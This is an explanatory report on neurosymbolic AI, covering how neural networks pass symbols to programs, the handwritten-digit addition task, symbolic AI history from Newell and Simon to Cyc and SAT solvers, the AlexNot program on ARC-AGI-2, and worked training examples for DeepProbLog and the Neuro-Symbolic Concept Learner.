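# Neurosymbolic systems: neural networks that produce symbols for programs to execute

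## How a neural network can hand symbols to a program

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to a program that computes by explicit rules. The network turns raw input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into symbols, and the program computes with them. For example, a system might use a network to read the amounts on photographed receipts and ordinary arithmetic to total them. Researchers have built such systems since at least the 1990s, and the term now covers a good deal of everyday practice. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) applies it even to language models (neural networks that produce text) when they write Python code and call an interpreter to run it.

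### What a network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The standard teaching example is reading a handwritten digit. The chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* builds a small network for this task. The input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers from 0 (white) to 1 (black). Each unit in the network multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The units are arranged in successive layers, and the last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs that together set how the output depends on the input. A typical deep network around 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights.

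Training sets the network's weights from examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. For every weight, the training algorithm works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Gradient descent then lowers the loss by subtracting the slope times a small step size from each weight. The textbook compares this to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. After many rounds of training, the textbook's 74-line program reads more than 96 percent of digits correctly.

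Training by gradient descent depends on the loss changing smoothly as the weights change. Perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neuron from the 1950s and 1960s, output either 0 or 1. A small change to a perceptron's weights often has no effect, and sometimes it flips the output and disrupts everything downstream, so there is no useful slope to follow. Later neurons replaced this hard step with a smooth curve, so they can output values such as 0.638, and a small change to a weight changes the output slightly.

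A network's outputs are continuous numbers. A digit reader usually ends with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. If only three digits were possible and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right digit. It is about 0.41 if the first digit is right, and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

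### Symbols, and what runs them

A symbol is a discrete token with a fixed role in a formal language. One example is the 7 on a calculator key. Pressing it enters exactly seven, and no key stands for a value between 7 and 8. A program is a list of exact instructions for handling symbols, such as a spreadsheet formula that totals a column. An executor runs the program, as the spreadsheet software runs that formula.

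A solver is a more general program that searches for values satisfying stated constraints. For example, an app that completes any Sudoku is a solver. The rules of Sudoku are its specification, a formal statement of what the output must satisfy but not how to find it. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) states these rules as a requirement that the digits in each row, column and box all differ.

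The symbolic layer of a larger system is the part that computes with symbols by explicit rules. It can be a program, a logic engine or a solver. An end-to-end network has no symbolic layer. It is a single network trained to go from raw input to final answer, like one in a plant-identification app that takes a photograph and outputs the name of the species.

The simplest way to turn softmax outputs such as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into a symbol is to pick the option with the highest output, as the textbook's network does with digits. The program then receives only the chosen digit, such as 7. But this brings back the hard step, because a small change to a weight usually leaves the chosen digit the same, and an error in the program's answer then gives no slope to train the network with. Designers who want to train the network through the program therefore often pass on all ten probabilities. Manhaeve,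 Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, give this as one reason for putting probability between networks and logic: gradient-based training can use real-valued probabilities far better than a bare true or false. In this report, a network "emits symbols" if it outputs either one symbol or a probability for each possible symbol.

The symbolic layer need not be smooth, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that it must be smooth as a misconception. One alternative to a smooth layer is to use logic to infer which symbols would have been consistent with the known answer, then train the network on those symbols as if they were labels. However, whatever passes between the network and the symbolic layer must have the same meaning in both. For example, if 0.7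 and 0.2 are the probabilities of independent events, the probability of both is 0.14, but forcing a network's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 does not make them follow this rule.

### Adding two handwritten digits

One small task recurs throughout this field. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DeepProbLog* to test a programming language whose logical rules can refer to the outputs of neural networks. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits, labeled only with the sum of the digits. For example, a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 have the label 8. People write the rule for addition by hand.

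Researchers call the digit in each image a concept, an intermediate symbol that means something to people. Concepts are hard to learn when they aren't labeled. A sum of 8 fits nine pairs of digits, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, and only the sums 0 and 18 determine both digits.

The images come from MNIST, a public collection with 60,000 training images by 250 writers and 10,000 test images by a different 250. Researchers usually use each image once, as *DeepProofLog* (2025) does, which yields 30,000 training pairs. They can make the task harder by replacing each single digit with a row of digits that forms a longer number. Two one-digit numbers have 19 possible sums, two two-digit numbers have 199, and each further digit multiplies the count by about ten. Longer numbers also leave fewer training examples, with only 300 when each number has 100 digits.

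Researchers still use digit addition. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) takes the single-digit version as its running example, and *Casper* (2026) goes up to pairs of 256-digit numbers. *Casper* also sums long lists of single digits. For comparison, it calculates that a digit reader with 99.5 percent accuracy per image would read every digit correctly about 99 percent of the time for two images and about 28 percent of the time for 256. Although the arithmetic is trivial, the task is useful because it separates reading the digits from adding them, so an experimenter can tell which step went wrong.

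### Four designs for the same sum

A programmer who works with symbols alone has to write the digit reader by hand. A first rule might be that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the lower right. But some people write a 9 with an open loop or a slanted stroke, and according to the textbook chapter, attempts to make such rules precise soon run into too many exceptions to manage. If the digit reader works, the addition is one line of code and always correct. This design needs no training examples and uses the sum labels only for checking.

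DeepProbLog is a trained hybrid, a system whose network learns its symbols from feedback that passes through a symbolic layer. Its program for adding the digits shown in two images is essentially one rule: the answer is Z if the network reads the first image as X, reads the second as Y, and Z equals X plus Y. The network is small, with about 44,000 weights and ten outputs. The program turns the two sets of digit probabilities into a probability for the labelled sum, and training passes the gradient of the loss back through that calculation to the network. The network can learn to read digits this way without any digit labels, although some hybrids learn reasoning shortcuts, in which the answers are right but the concepts have the wrong meanings. Because the rule is separate from the network, a designer can replace it with a rule for longer numbers and keep the trained digit reader.

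For comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network on the same pairs. It takes the two images side by side and picks one of the 19 possible sums. It has no output for individual digits and no rule for adding, and it treats the sums 8 and 9 simply as separate categories. Training it didn't require anyone to write down the addition rule or even know it.

More recent end-to-end models write the sum as text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of answers. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, trained vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, on pictures of two numbers, each shown as a row of handwritten digits. In the prompt, they described the rows as two numbers, gave the rule that *y* is their sum, and asked for the value of *y*.

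A code-writing model, finally, is a language model that writes a program which then runs outside it. Given the request in plain words, it might produce this:

```
a = read_digit("first.png")
b = read_digit("second.png")
print(a + b)
```

A Python interpreter runs the code that the model writes. The model learned to program during its general training, so this design needs neither sum labels nor a hand-written rule. The code still needs something to do the job of `read_digit`, though. In ViperGPT, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, the generated code calls other pretrained networks. A code-writing model that repeatedly runs its code, reads the result and revises the code is a coding agent.

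Some systems fall between the trained hybrid and the code-writing model. A person writes the program, and a general-purpose model supplies the symbols without special training for the task. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, call this neuro-symbolic prompting and test it on sums of five handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues built a similar system. In their example, a vision-language model reads two rows as 640 and 280, a converter turns these numbers into binary, and a fixed logic circuit adds them to get 1110011000, or 920.

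### Ways of joining the two parts

In the hybrids above, the network passes its output to the program. A chatbot does the same when it calls a tool such as a calculator, a solver or a code interpreter, but it also gets the result back as text. In the lecture slides *Neurosymbolic AI*, Szeider (2026) describes tool calling as the bridge between the two sides.

The program can also call the network. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) searches for a short program that separates one group of pictures from another. It writes the programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task, and some of its operations query a vision-language model.

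In other systems, a network guides a search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a search procedure explores the tree of possible games allowed by the rules of Go, and a network proposes which branches to explore. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in the same way, and the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows.

Designers can also use rules in training, by turning a rule into a penalty that grows as the network's outputs depart from it and adding that penalty to the loss. The trained network has learned some of the rule and may run without a symbolic layer. Marra and colleagues contrast this with a shield, a layer that checks each proposed output or action while the system runs and can repair or reject it. A penalty only makes violations less likely, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on future inputs.

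Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types. In his "Neural | Symbolic" type, a neural network feeds a symbolic program. In "Symbolic[Neuro]", a symbolic search calls a neural network, as in AlphaGo. Another type includes ordinary language models, because their inputs and outputs are words, so the term "neurosymbolic" can apply broadly. Chiatti and colleagues instead rate systems on sliding scales for how they reason, what assurances they give, how people can exchange knowledge with them and how they learn. The following sections focus on networks that feed a program.

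### Where the four positions part

Each of the four designs has supporters who consider it the best route to capable systems. The oldest view is that people should write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, and that machines should compute with those alone. Supporters of trained hybrids want a network to learn its symbols through a symbolic layer, so that the rules help train the network. Supporters of end-to-end learning believe that one network with enough data and computing power will learn a better way to get from input to answer than people can design. LeCun and colleagues made a similar argument when they predicted further successes for deep learning because it needs so little engineering by hand. The newest view is that a general language model should write the program and an executor should do the exact computation.

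They disagree on these questions:

- Do the symbols that a network learns mean what its designers intended, when only the final answers had labels?
- Do explicit rules help a system cope with inputs unlike its training data, and do they reduce the amount of data it needs?
- Does running a program produce more correct answers than letting a model reason in words or images?
- Should an AI system write its mathematical proofs in prose, or in a formal language that a proof checker can verify?
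- How much can a symbolic layer guarantee if the network that feeds it misreads the input?
- What does each design cost, both in people's time to write the rules and in computing power to train and run the system?

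## The case for symbols alone

From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked with symbols alone. They wrote facts and rules in formal languages and built programs to search through them or reason from them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the approach its best-known theoretical defense in their 1975 Turing Award lecture.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as charges in a memory chip. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. In a chess program, for example, "knight on f3" designates a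 piece, because the program's choice of move depends on where that piece stands. An expression can also designate a process, such as moving the knight, and the system interprets the expression by carrying out the process.

Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short, general statement from which researchers learn what kind of cause to look for. They also stress that their hypothesis is empirical and could be false.

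Early programs gave this view some support. In 1955 and 1956, Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

The claim of sufficiency is hard to refute, because a better-organized program might always succeed where earlier ones failed. The claim of necessity is easier to refute. It would be false if an end-to-end network showed general intelligence and analysis found no symbol system in it. The network would still be a counterexample even though it runs on a digital computer, which is itself a symbol system, because Newell and Simon's claim was about the architecture of the intelligent system and not only about what a universal computer can compute.

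### A conclusion from three rules

The practical case for symbols is easier to see in an example. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a formal language. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives three examples of what it set out to encode: daughters are children, parents love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. With variables in place of people, they become:

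1. IF x is a daughter of y, THEN x is a child of y.
2. IF x is a child of y, THEN y loves x.
3. IF y loves x AND y sees x, THEN y smiles.

Suppose someone enters the facts that Mei is a daughter of Tom and that Tom sees Mei. An inference engine, a program that applies rules to facts, looks for a rule whose IF part fits. Rule 1 fits, with Mei as x and Tom as y, so the engine adds the fact that Mei is a child of Tom. That new fact fits rule 2, so the engine adds that Tom loves Mei. Together with the fact that Tom sees Mei, this satisfies rule 3, so the engine adds that Tom smiles, a conclusion that nobody entered and that no single rule could produce from the original facts.

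The inference is exact. The engine only matches patterns, so it would derive the same result if every "loves" in the rules were replaced with "R17". If the rules and facts are true, the conclusion is also true, however many steps it takes. By contrast, a digit reader's occasional mistakes add up over a long row of images.

People can also read the rules and correct them. If Tom doesn't smile because he and Mei are estranged, a person can trace the false conclusion back to rule 2 and edit it. Newell and Simon similarly argued that programs in general aren't black boxes, and that running one a few times and looking inside can reveal a flaw. Correcting a neural network usually means training it further, which changes many weights at once and may alter its answers to other questions.

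Finally, the rules apply to new cases without retraining. Once someone enters the names of another parent and daughter, all three rules cover them. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that symbolic databases can help an AI system carry knowledge from one situation to another, and that this makes reasoning more efficient.

### Expert systems, Cyc and solvers

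The first commercial success of AI came from expert systems, which combine an inference engine with rules taken from specialists in one field. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules from their chemical formulas and readings from a mass spectrometer. MYCIN used about 450 rules to diagnose bacterial infections of the blood and suggest further laboratory tests. It performed as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, chose the components for orders of the company's VAX computers, which cut the time this took from up to 90 days to about 90 minutes.

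Cyc extended the method from specialist fields to everyday life. It now holds more than 25 million axioms, or statements it takes as true. According to Scientific American, Cyc has contributed to various AI projects and inspired others, including Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of more than 500 billion facts. These totals measure how much knowledge people have encoded, but not how often a system reasons correctly with it.

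Solvers have a stronger record. A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula whose variables can each be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. For example, a work schedule might require that Ana work on Monday or Tuesday, that Ana and Ben not both work on Monday, and that Ben work on Monday. Since Ben must work on Monday, Ana can't, so she must work on Tuesday. When no value follows directly, the solver guesses one and works out the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it, so that it never tries that combination again.

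Trying every combination of values is impractical even for small formulas, because twenty variables have about a million combinations and each extra variable doubles the number. Yet modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, as Szeider points out, and they have reshaped planning, optimization and verification (proving that a chip or program meets its specification). Solvers still can't handle the worst cases, but many practical formulas have enough structure for them to exploit.

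### Why the approach lost its lead

Expert systems had begun to disappoint by the late 1980s, and in the early 2010s neural networks began to far outperform symbolic systems. One reason was the labor of writing knowledge by hand. Engineers had to interview specialists, turn what they said into rules, and keep the rules consistent as their number grew. The finished systems also failed on problems even slightly outside their field.

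Everyday knowledge is harder still to write down, because its rules have so many exceptions. Not all people love their children, and the sight of a loved one doesn't always bring a smile. An engineer could add "AND y is not estranged from x" to rule 2, but then the engine can conclude nothing about Tom until someone records that he and Mei are on good terms. The engineer could instead have the engine assume good terms unless it has a fact to the contrary. But a new fact could then overturn earlier conclusions, which the engine would have to find and withdraw. Rule 3 would need similar exceptions for illness, grief and bad news.

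Kaelbling's criticism of Cyc starts from this problem. In her view, general rules make reasoning efficient but lose accuracy in subjects full of exceptions. She told Scientific American that Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". She still recommends symbols wherever they help. Her view fits the record of expert systems, which did best in narrow technical fields where a few hundred rules could accomplish a lot.

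Symbolic systems also had no good way to turn pixels into symbols. Rule 3 needs the fact that Tom sees Mei, and no rule in the example can extract that fact from a camera image. A programmer who tries to write such rules has the same trouble as with the handwritten 9, on a much larger scale. With expert systems, people typed in the symptoms or customer orders themselves. Newell and Simon's definition includes designation, which requires a connection between symbols and the objects they stand for, but it doesn't explain how to build that connection from raw pixels. Neural networks can learn the connection from examples.

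The last obstacle, which affected even the best solvers, was that most people can't state their problems formally. In constraint programming, a person lists variables, the values each can take and the combinations allowed, and a solver finds a solution. Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the field, had hoped to remove the need for programming skill. He described the goal in 1997 as "The user states the problem, the computer solves it." Szeider sees stating the problem as the main difficulty. For example, almost no one who wants a fair timetable can write the constraints that define "fair".

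Even a correctly stated problem may take too long to solve. Suppose a delivery company has ten identical trucks. Swapping their labels turns any plan into 3,628,800 versions that differ only in those labels, and a solver may search through them all unless someone adds a constraint to rule out the duplicates. According to Szeider, one extra constraint can cut solving time from days to seconds, but most users lack the expertise to know which one to add. Freuder told Scallan (2026), in *Thinking big*, that constraint algorithms could in theory solve any properly stated problem, though some might take the age of the universe. He also thinks that chatbots are now achieving his goal, since people can tell them what they want in ordinary language.

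### AlexNot, a recent system without a neural network

A recent experiment suggests that purely symbolic systems can do more than this history implies. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, a program with no neural network, and test it on the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows two to six pairs of colored "before" and "after" grids that all follow the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, a rule might be to mirror the grid and then recolor its largest shape.

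No two tasks share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance. Each task also has only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary neural network training. The rules use only concepts that nearly all people have, such as movement, counting, and same versus different. Most people can solve most of the tasks, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, designed this second version to resist brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of programs until one fits.

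AlexNot nevertheless searches for programs. Its search is evolutionary. It generates candidate programs, favors those that score well, varies them, and repeats the process. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on the core concepts guide the search towards promising candidates. The search produces readable programs ranked by plausibility, so AlexNot can consider several hypotheses about a rule at once.

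The score rewards compression. A good program is a short description of the examples, so AlexNot penalizes both error and complexity. Suppose the hidden rule is to mirror each grid. A program that stores every "after" grid makes no errors on the examples, but it is long and cannot transform a new grid. A program that leaves every grid unchanged is very short but gets many cells wrong. The program "mirror the grid" is short and makes no errors, so it gets the best score.

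This criterion has a basis in probability theory. In the standard version, the total cost of a program is its length in bits plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors:

total cost = length of program + length of corrections

Each extra bit in the total description halves the program's probability. A 20-bit program with no errors is therefore 2⁷, or 128, times as probable as a 12-bit program that needs 15 bits of corrections, since the latter takes 27 bits in total. The program with the shortest total description is the most probable explanation, provided that simpler rules really are more likely in advance.

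AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the benchmark's public evaluation tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three entries in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists as 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 percent. They put AlexNot's cost at less than one five-thousandth of theirs. The comparison is loose because the contest used private tasks, while developers can study the public ones.

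Current language models score far higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, reached 91.25 percent on the private tasks. Small neural networks have also passed AlexNot, including one with only 76 million weights that scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. AlexNot's advantage is its low cost. In December 2025, a system built on GPT-5.2 reached 75 percent on the public tasks for just under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That is roughly 200,000 times AlexNot's cost per task.

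Program search is still useful in top-ranked systems, but language models now propose the candidate programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which several coding agents write and test programs that transform the grids. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard.

On this benchmark, AlexNot also avoids most of the difficulties that held back earlier symbolic systems. The grids are given as cells with exact colors, so AlexNot doesn't have to interpret a photograph. The examples define the problem, so no user has to formalize it. A small set of core concepts covers every task, and the rules have no exceptions. AlexNot's score is therefore evidence that symbolic search can discover unfamiliar rules, but not that it can handle the difficulties that defeated Cyc. Case and Danger did apply a variant to noisier data,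 and it recovered known differential equations from sparse measurements in physics, the life sciences and business.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept that symbolic reasoning can make AI cheaper and easier to inspect. They don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they got a better score by combining AlexNot with a neural system than either achieved alone.

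## The case for training a network and a symbolic reasoner together

AlexNot scored better combined with a neural system than on its own. Supporters of trained hybrids want to integrate rules and networks more closely, so that the rules also help train the network. They start by dividing the work between a neural network, which sorts noisy images, sounds and text into categories, and logic, which draws exact conclusions from those categories.

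### The argument from division of labor

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave*, consider a network that has learned to add two handwritten digits. Once people know that the network computes a sum, they would do better to run the addition symbolically, which is exact and works for numbers of any size.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also point out that learning and reasoning have opposite difficulties. To learn that every *x* has some property, a system would in theory have to see every *x*, but a logic engine can apply such a statement easily. The statement that some *x* has the property is easy to learn, since one example is enough, but harder to reason with, because the engine has to draw conclusions about an unidentified object.

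In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the case with an even simpler function. He describes training a basic layered network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers such as 0010, 1000 and 1010. People see at once that the output repeats the input. The network copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically returns 1110. Each output has its own weights, and during training the correct value for the rightmost output was always 0. Adding more layers or units didn't help.

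A programmer would write "return *x*", which works for every value of *x*. Marcus concludes that robust AI needs variables and operations on them. But these operations provide no way of learning from data, so he wants to combine them with something like deep learning.

Marcus notes that whether a neural network has the weakness in the copying example depends on how the designer represents the problem. A network that used the same weights for every position could learn from the first three digits how to copy the fourth. But the designer would then have supplied part of the rule, namely that all positions work alike.

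Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven, which developed DeepProbLog, also wants to include probability. Manhaeve and colleagues argue that a hybrid should include purely neural, purely logical and purely probabilistic methods as special cases. They therefore made the smallest addition to ProbLog, an existing probabilistic logic language, that would let it use a neural network, rather than building reasoning into the network's architecture.

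Training the two parts together is useful when only the final answers have labels, because the rules then determine which readings of the images fit each answer. If people had labeled every digit, an engineer could train the digit reader first and attach the addition afterwards.

### From rules as weights to programs for questions

The idea of joining logic and neural networks is as old as neural networks. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, trace it to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nervous activity as a logical calculus. Symbolic and neural network researchers later formed separate communities with their own conferences and journals, which Tran and colleagues believe slowed progress.

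In the 1990s Ron Sun argued for hybrid models, and Jude Shavlik showed how to translate a limited part of logic into a neural network. The translation sets a unit's starting weights so that the unit behaves like a rule. For example, to represent the rule "IF fever AND stiff neck THEN suspect meningitis", a unit could give each symptom a weight of 4, subtract 6 from the total, and pass the result through the logistic function, a smooth version of a step from 0 to 1. The result is 2 with both symptoms, which gives an output of 0.88, and −2 with only one, which gives 0.12.

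Training on patient records can then adjust these weights to correct a rule that is slightly wrong. Researchers also developed ways to read rules back out of a trained network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare translating rules into a network to compiling a program, and reading them back out to decompiling it.

These networks had no good way to represent variables. The rule that a daughter of *y* is a child of *y* covers any two people, but the network needs a separate unit for each pair. For 100 people, it needs 9,900 units just to represent "is a daughter of". The early hybrids also attracted little interest. According to Marcus, their results weren't compelling, perhaps partly because the networks of the time were too weak, and the hybrids were caught between two hostile camps.

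Work on rules as weights continues with Tran and colleagues' Logical Boltzmann Machine, a network built from the formulas of propositional logic, the kind of logic without variables. The network assigns a number called energy to each combination of true and false values, and the combinations that satisfy the formulas get the lowest energy. It learned better than a purely symbolic system, a purely neural one and another hybrid on five of seven datasets.

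A second group of hybrid systems kept the symbols outside the network and used them to organize its computation. In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which answer questions about images. The grammar of the question determines which small networks, called modules, to connect. For "What color is the cube?", one module might locate the cube and pass its location to another that identifies the color. The symbols determine the layout, but the modules exchange grids of numbers, so most of the reasoning still takes place inside neural networks.

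Researchers compared such systems on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions that require several steps of reasoning. The original module networks answered 72.1 percent of the questions correctly, while people answered 92.6 percent correctly. The networks also needed 700,000 training questions, each paired with its correct program.

NS-VQA, which Kexin Yi and colleagues published in 2018, moved the reasoning into a symbolic layer. One network turned the picture into a list of objects, with entries such as "large red metal cube". Another turned the question into a program, and an ordinary executor ran it on the list. NS-VQA needed only about 200 labeled programs, but its vision network had to train on scenes in which every object's color, shape, size and material was labeled. The vision network did not learn from the answers to the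 questions.

### How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers a question

Mao, Gan and colleagues removed the need for those labels in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019). Their system learns colors, shapes and spatial relations from pictures paired with questions and answers. Suppose someone shows it a picture of, from left to right, a red sphere, a blue cylinder, a green cube and a red cylinder, and asks, "What shape is the red object left of the green cube?"

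A pretrained detector first draws a box around each object. It learned from 4,000 generated images with labeled boxes, so the system depends on some labels besides the answers. A second network converts each box into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the object. The vector also includes information from the whole image, because whether an object counts as "large" or "left" depends on the rest of the scene.

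Next, the system compares objects with concepts. For each attribute, such as shape, a small network maps the object's vector into a separate space. That space also contains one vector for each possible shape, and the system learns these concept vectors during training. It measures how closely the object's vector points in the same direction as the vector for "cube". This similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. A formula turns it into a probability:

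P(object is a cube) = σ((similarity − γ) / τ)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the similarity at which the probability is 0.5, and τ controls how sharply the probability changes around that point. For example, if γ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, a similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.05. For a relation such as "left of", the system joins the vectors of two objects and classifies the pair in the same way.

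Meanwhile, a parser turns the question into a program. The parser is a neural network that reads the question word by word and then builds the program from the outermost operation inwards. It writes in a domain-specific language with 13 operations, such as Filter, Relate, Query and Count. A hand-written list tells it which words name concepts. For the example, the program is:

```
Query(Shape, Filter(Red, Relate(Left, Filter(Green Cube, Scene))))
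```

The executor runs this program from the inside out. After each operation it holds a mask, which gives every object a probability of belonging to the current selection. With made-up but realistic numbers, the masks might look like this:

| Operation | Red sphere | Blue cylinder | Green cube | Red cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: select everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter: green cube | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
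| Relate: left of that object | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Filter: red | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Filter gives each object the lower of two numbers, its value in the old mask and the probability that it fits the concept. The blue cylinder drops from 0.97 to 0.02 in the last row because it is almost certainly not red. Relate starts from a single object, so the executor first rescales the mask to sum to 1, which here puts more than 99 percent of the weight on the green cube. Query rescales the last mask in the same way and looks up the shape of the selected object. The answer is "sphere", with a probability of about 0.97.

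If the answer were wrong, an engineer could inspect the program and the masks to see whether the system had misread the question, a color or a position.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Training adjusts the system to make the right answer more probable. Ordinary gradient descent works for the vision part because a slight change in a concept vector slightly changes the similarities, then the masks, and finally the probability of "sphere". The training algorithm can follow this chain backwards. In the example, it would turn the sphere's vector and the concept vector for "sphere" towards each other.

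The parser can't learn this way because its choices are discrete. No operation lies halfway between Filter and Relate, so a program can't change slightly. Mao and colleagues therefore train the parser with REINFORCE, a method for learning by trial and reward. The parser samples a program according to its current probabilities, and the executor runs it. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training updates the parser's weights by the reward times the gradient of the logarithm of the program's probability, so a rewarded program becomes more likely and an unrewarded one causes no change.

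Suppose the parser gives the correct program a probability of 0.3 and the same program with Right in place of Left a probability of 0.7. The second program finds the red cylinder, returns "cylinder" and receives a reward of 0. About three times in ten, the parser samples the correct program, which returns "sphere" and receives a reward of 1. The update then raises that program's probability above 0.3.

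A wrong program can also earn the reward by luck. If a red object stands to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that confuses the sphere with the cube still finds the right object. Mao and colleagues rely on varied scenes to correct this, since a wrong program will fail in some of them. For part of the training, they also replace sampling programs at random with a complete search. They freeze the vision part, run every valid program for a question, and train the parser on those that give the right answer, weighted by the probability the parser already assigns them. This gives the exact gradient instead of a noisy estimate.

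The two parts can also block each other's progress, because neither works at the start of training. The vision part gets useful feedback only if the program is right, and the parser gets meaningful rewards only if the vision part recognizes the objects. Mao and colleagues solve this with a curriculum, a fixed order from easy examples to hard ones. It starts with short questions about single objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?", then adds relations such as "left of", and then moves to the full range of questions. Over the same period, the scenes grow from 3 objects to 10.

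Training failed without this curriculum. When Mao and colleagues used scenes of all sizes from the start, the vision part did no better than guessing, even on the simplest questions. Joint training also didn't converge when they used questions of all lengths from the start. With the curriculum, the system answered about 99 percent of CLEVR questions correctly after training on a tenth of the images. On real photographs, it was only about as accurate as end-to-end networks, and it relied on a standard grammar parser to produce the programs.

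### How DeepProbLog learns digits from sums

People write DeepProbLog's programs, so it has no parser to train. One training example from the digit-addition task shows how the network learns to read digits by training on their sum.

Suppose the label is 7. The network takes the first image to be a 3 with probability 0.8 or a 5 with probability 0.2. It takes the second to be a 4 with probability 0.7 or a 2 with probability 0.3. Two combinations add up to 7, namely 3 with 4 and 5 with 2. They can't both be true, so their probabilities add:

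P(sum = 7) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48. Its derivatives show how it would respond to a change in each probability for the first image:

- for "3": −0.7 / 0.62 ≈ −1.13
- for "5": −0.3 / 0.62 ≈ −0.48

Both derivatives are negative, because more probability on either digit would make a sum of 7 more likely. The derivative for "3" has the larger magnitude because the 4 it pairs with is more probable than the 2. But the network can't raise both probabilities, since its softmax outputs always sum to 1. When the gradient passes back through the softmax, it becomes about −0.10 for the raw score of "3" and +0.10 for the raw score of "5". Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "3" and lowers that of "5".

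The same result follows from calculating what the label implies about each image. If the sum is 7, the probability that the first digit is a 3 is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. The network had assigned this a probability of 0.80, so the correction is about 0.10. For the second image, the label implies a probability of about 0.90 for "4", but the network had assigned 0.70, so the correction is larger, about 0.20.

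A label can also push the network the wrong way. If the network had started out favoring 5 and 2, the same sum of 7 would have strengthened that mistake, and other examples would have to correct it. For instance, a sum of 0 means both digits are zeros, so the network learns directly what a zero looks like. Once the network can read zeros, it can learn an unknown digit paired with a zero, because the sum equals that digit.

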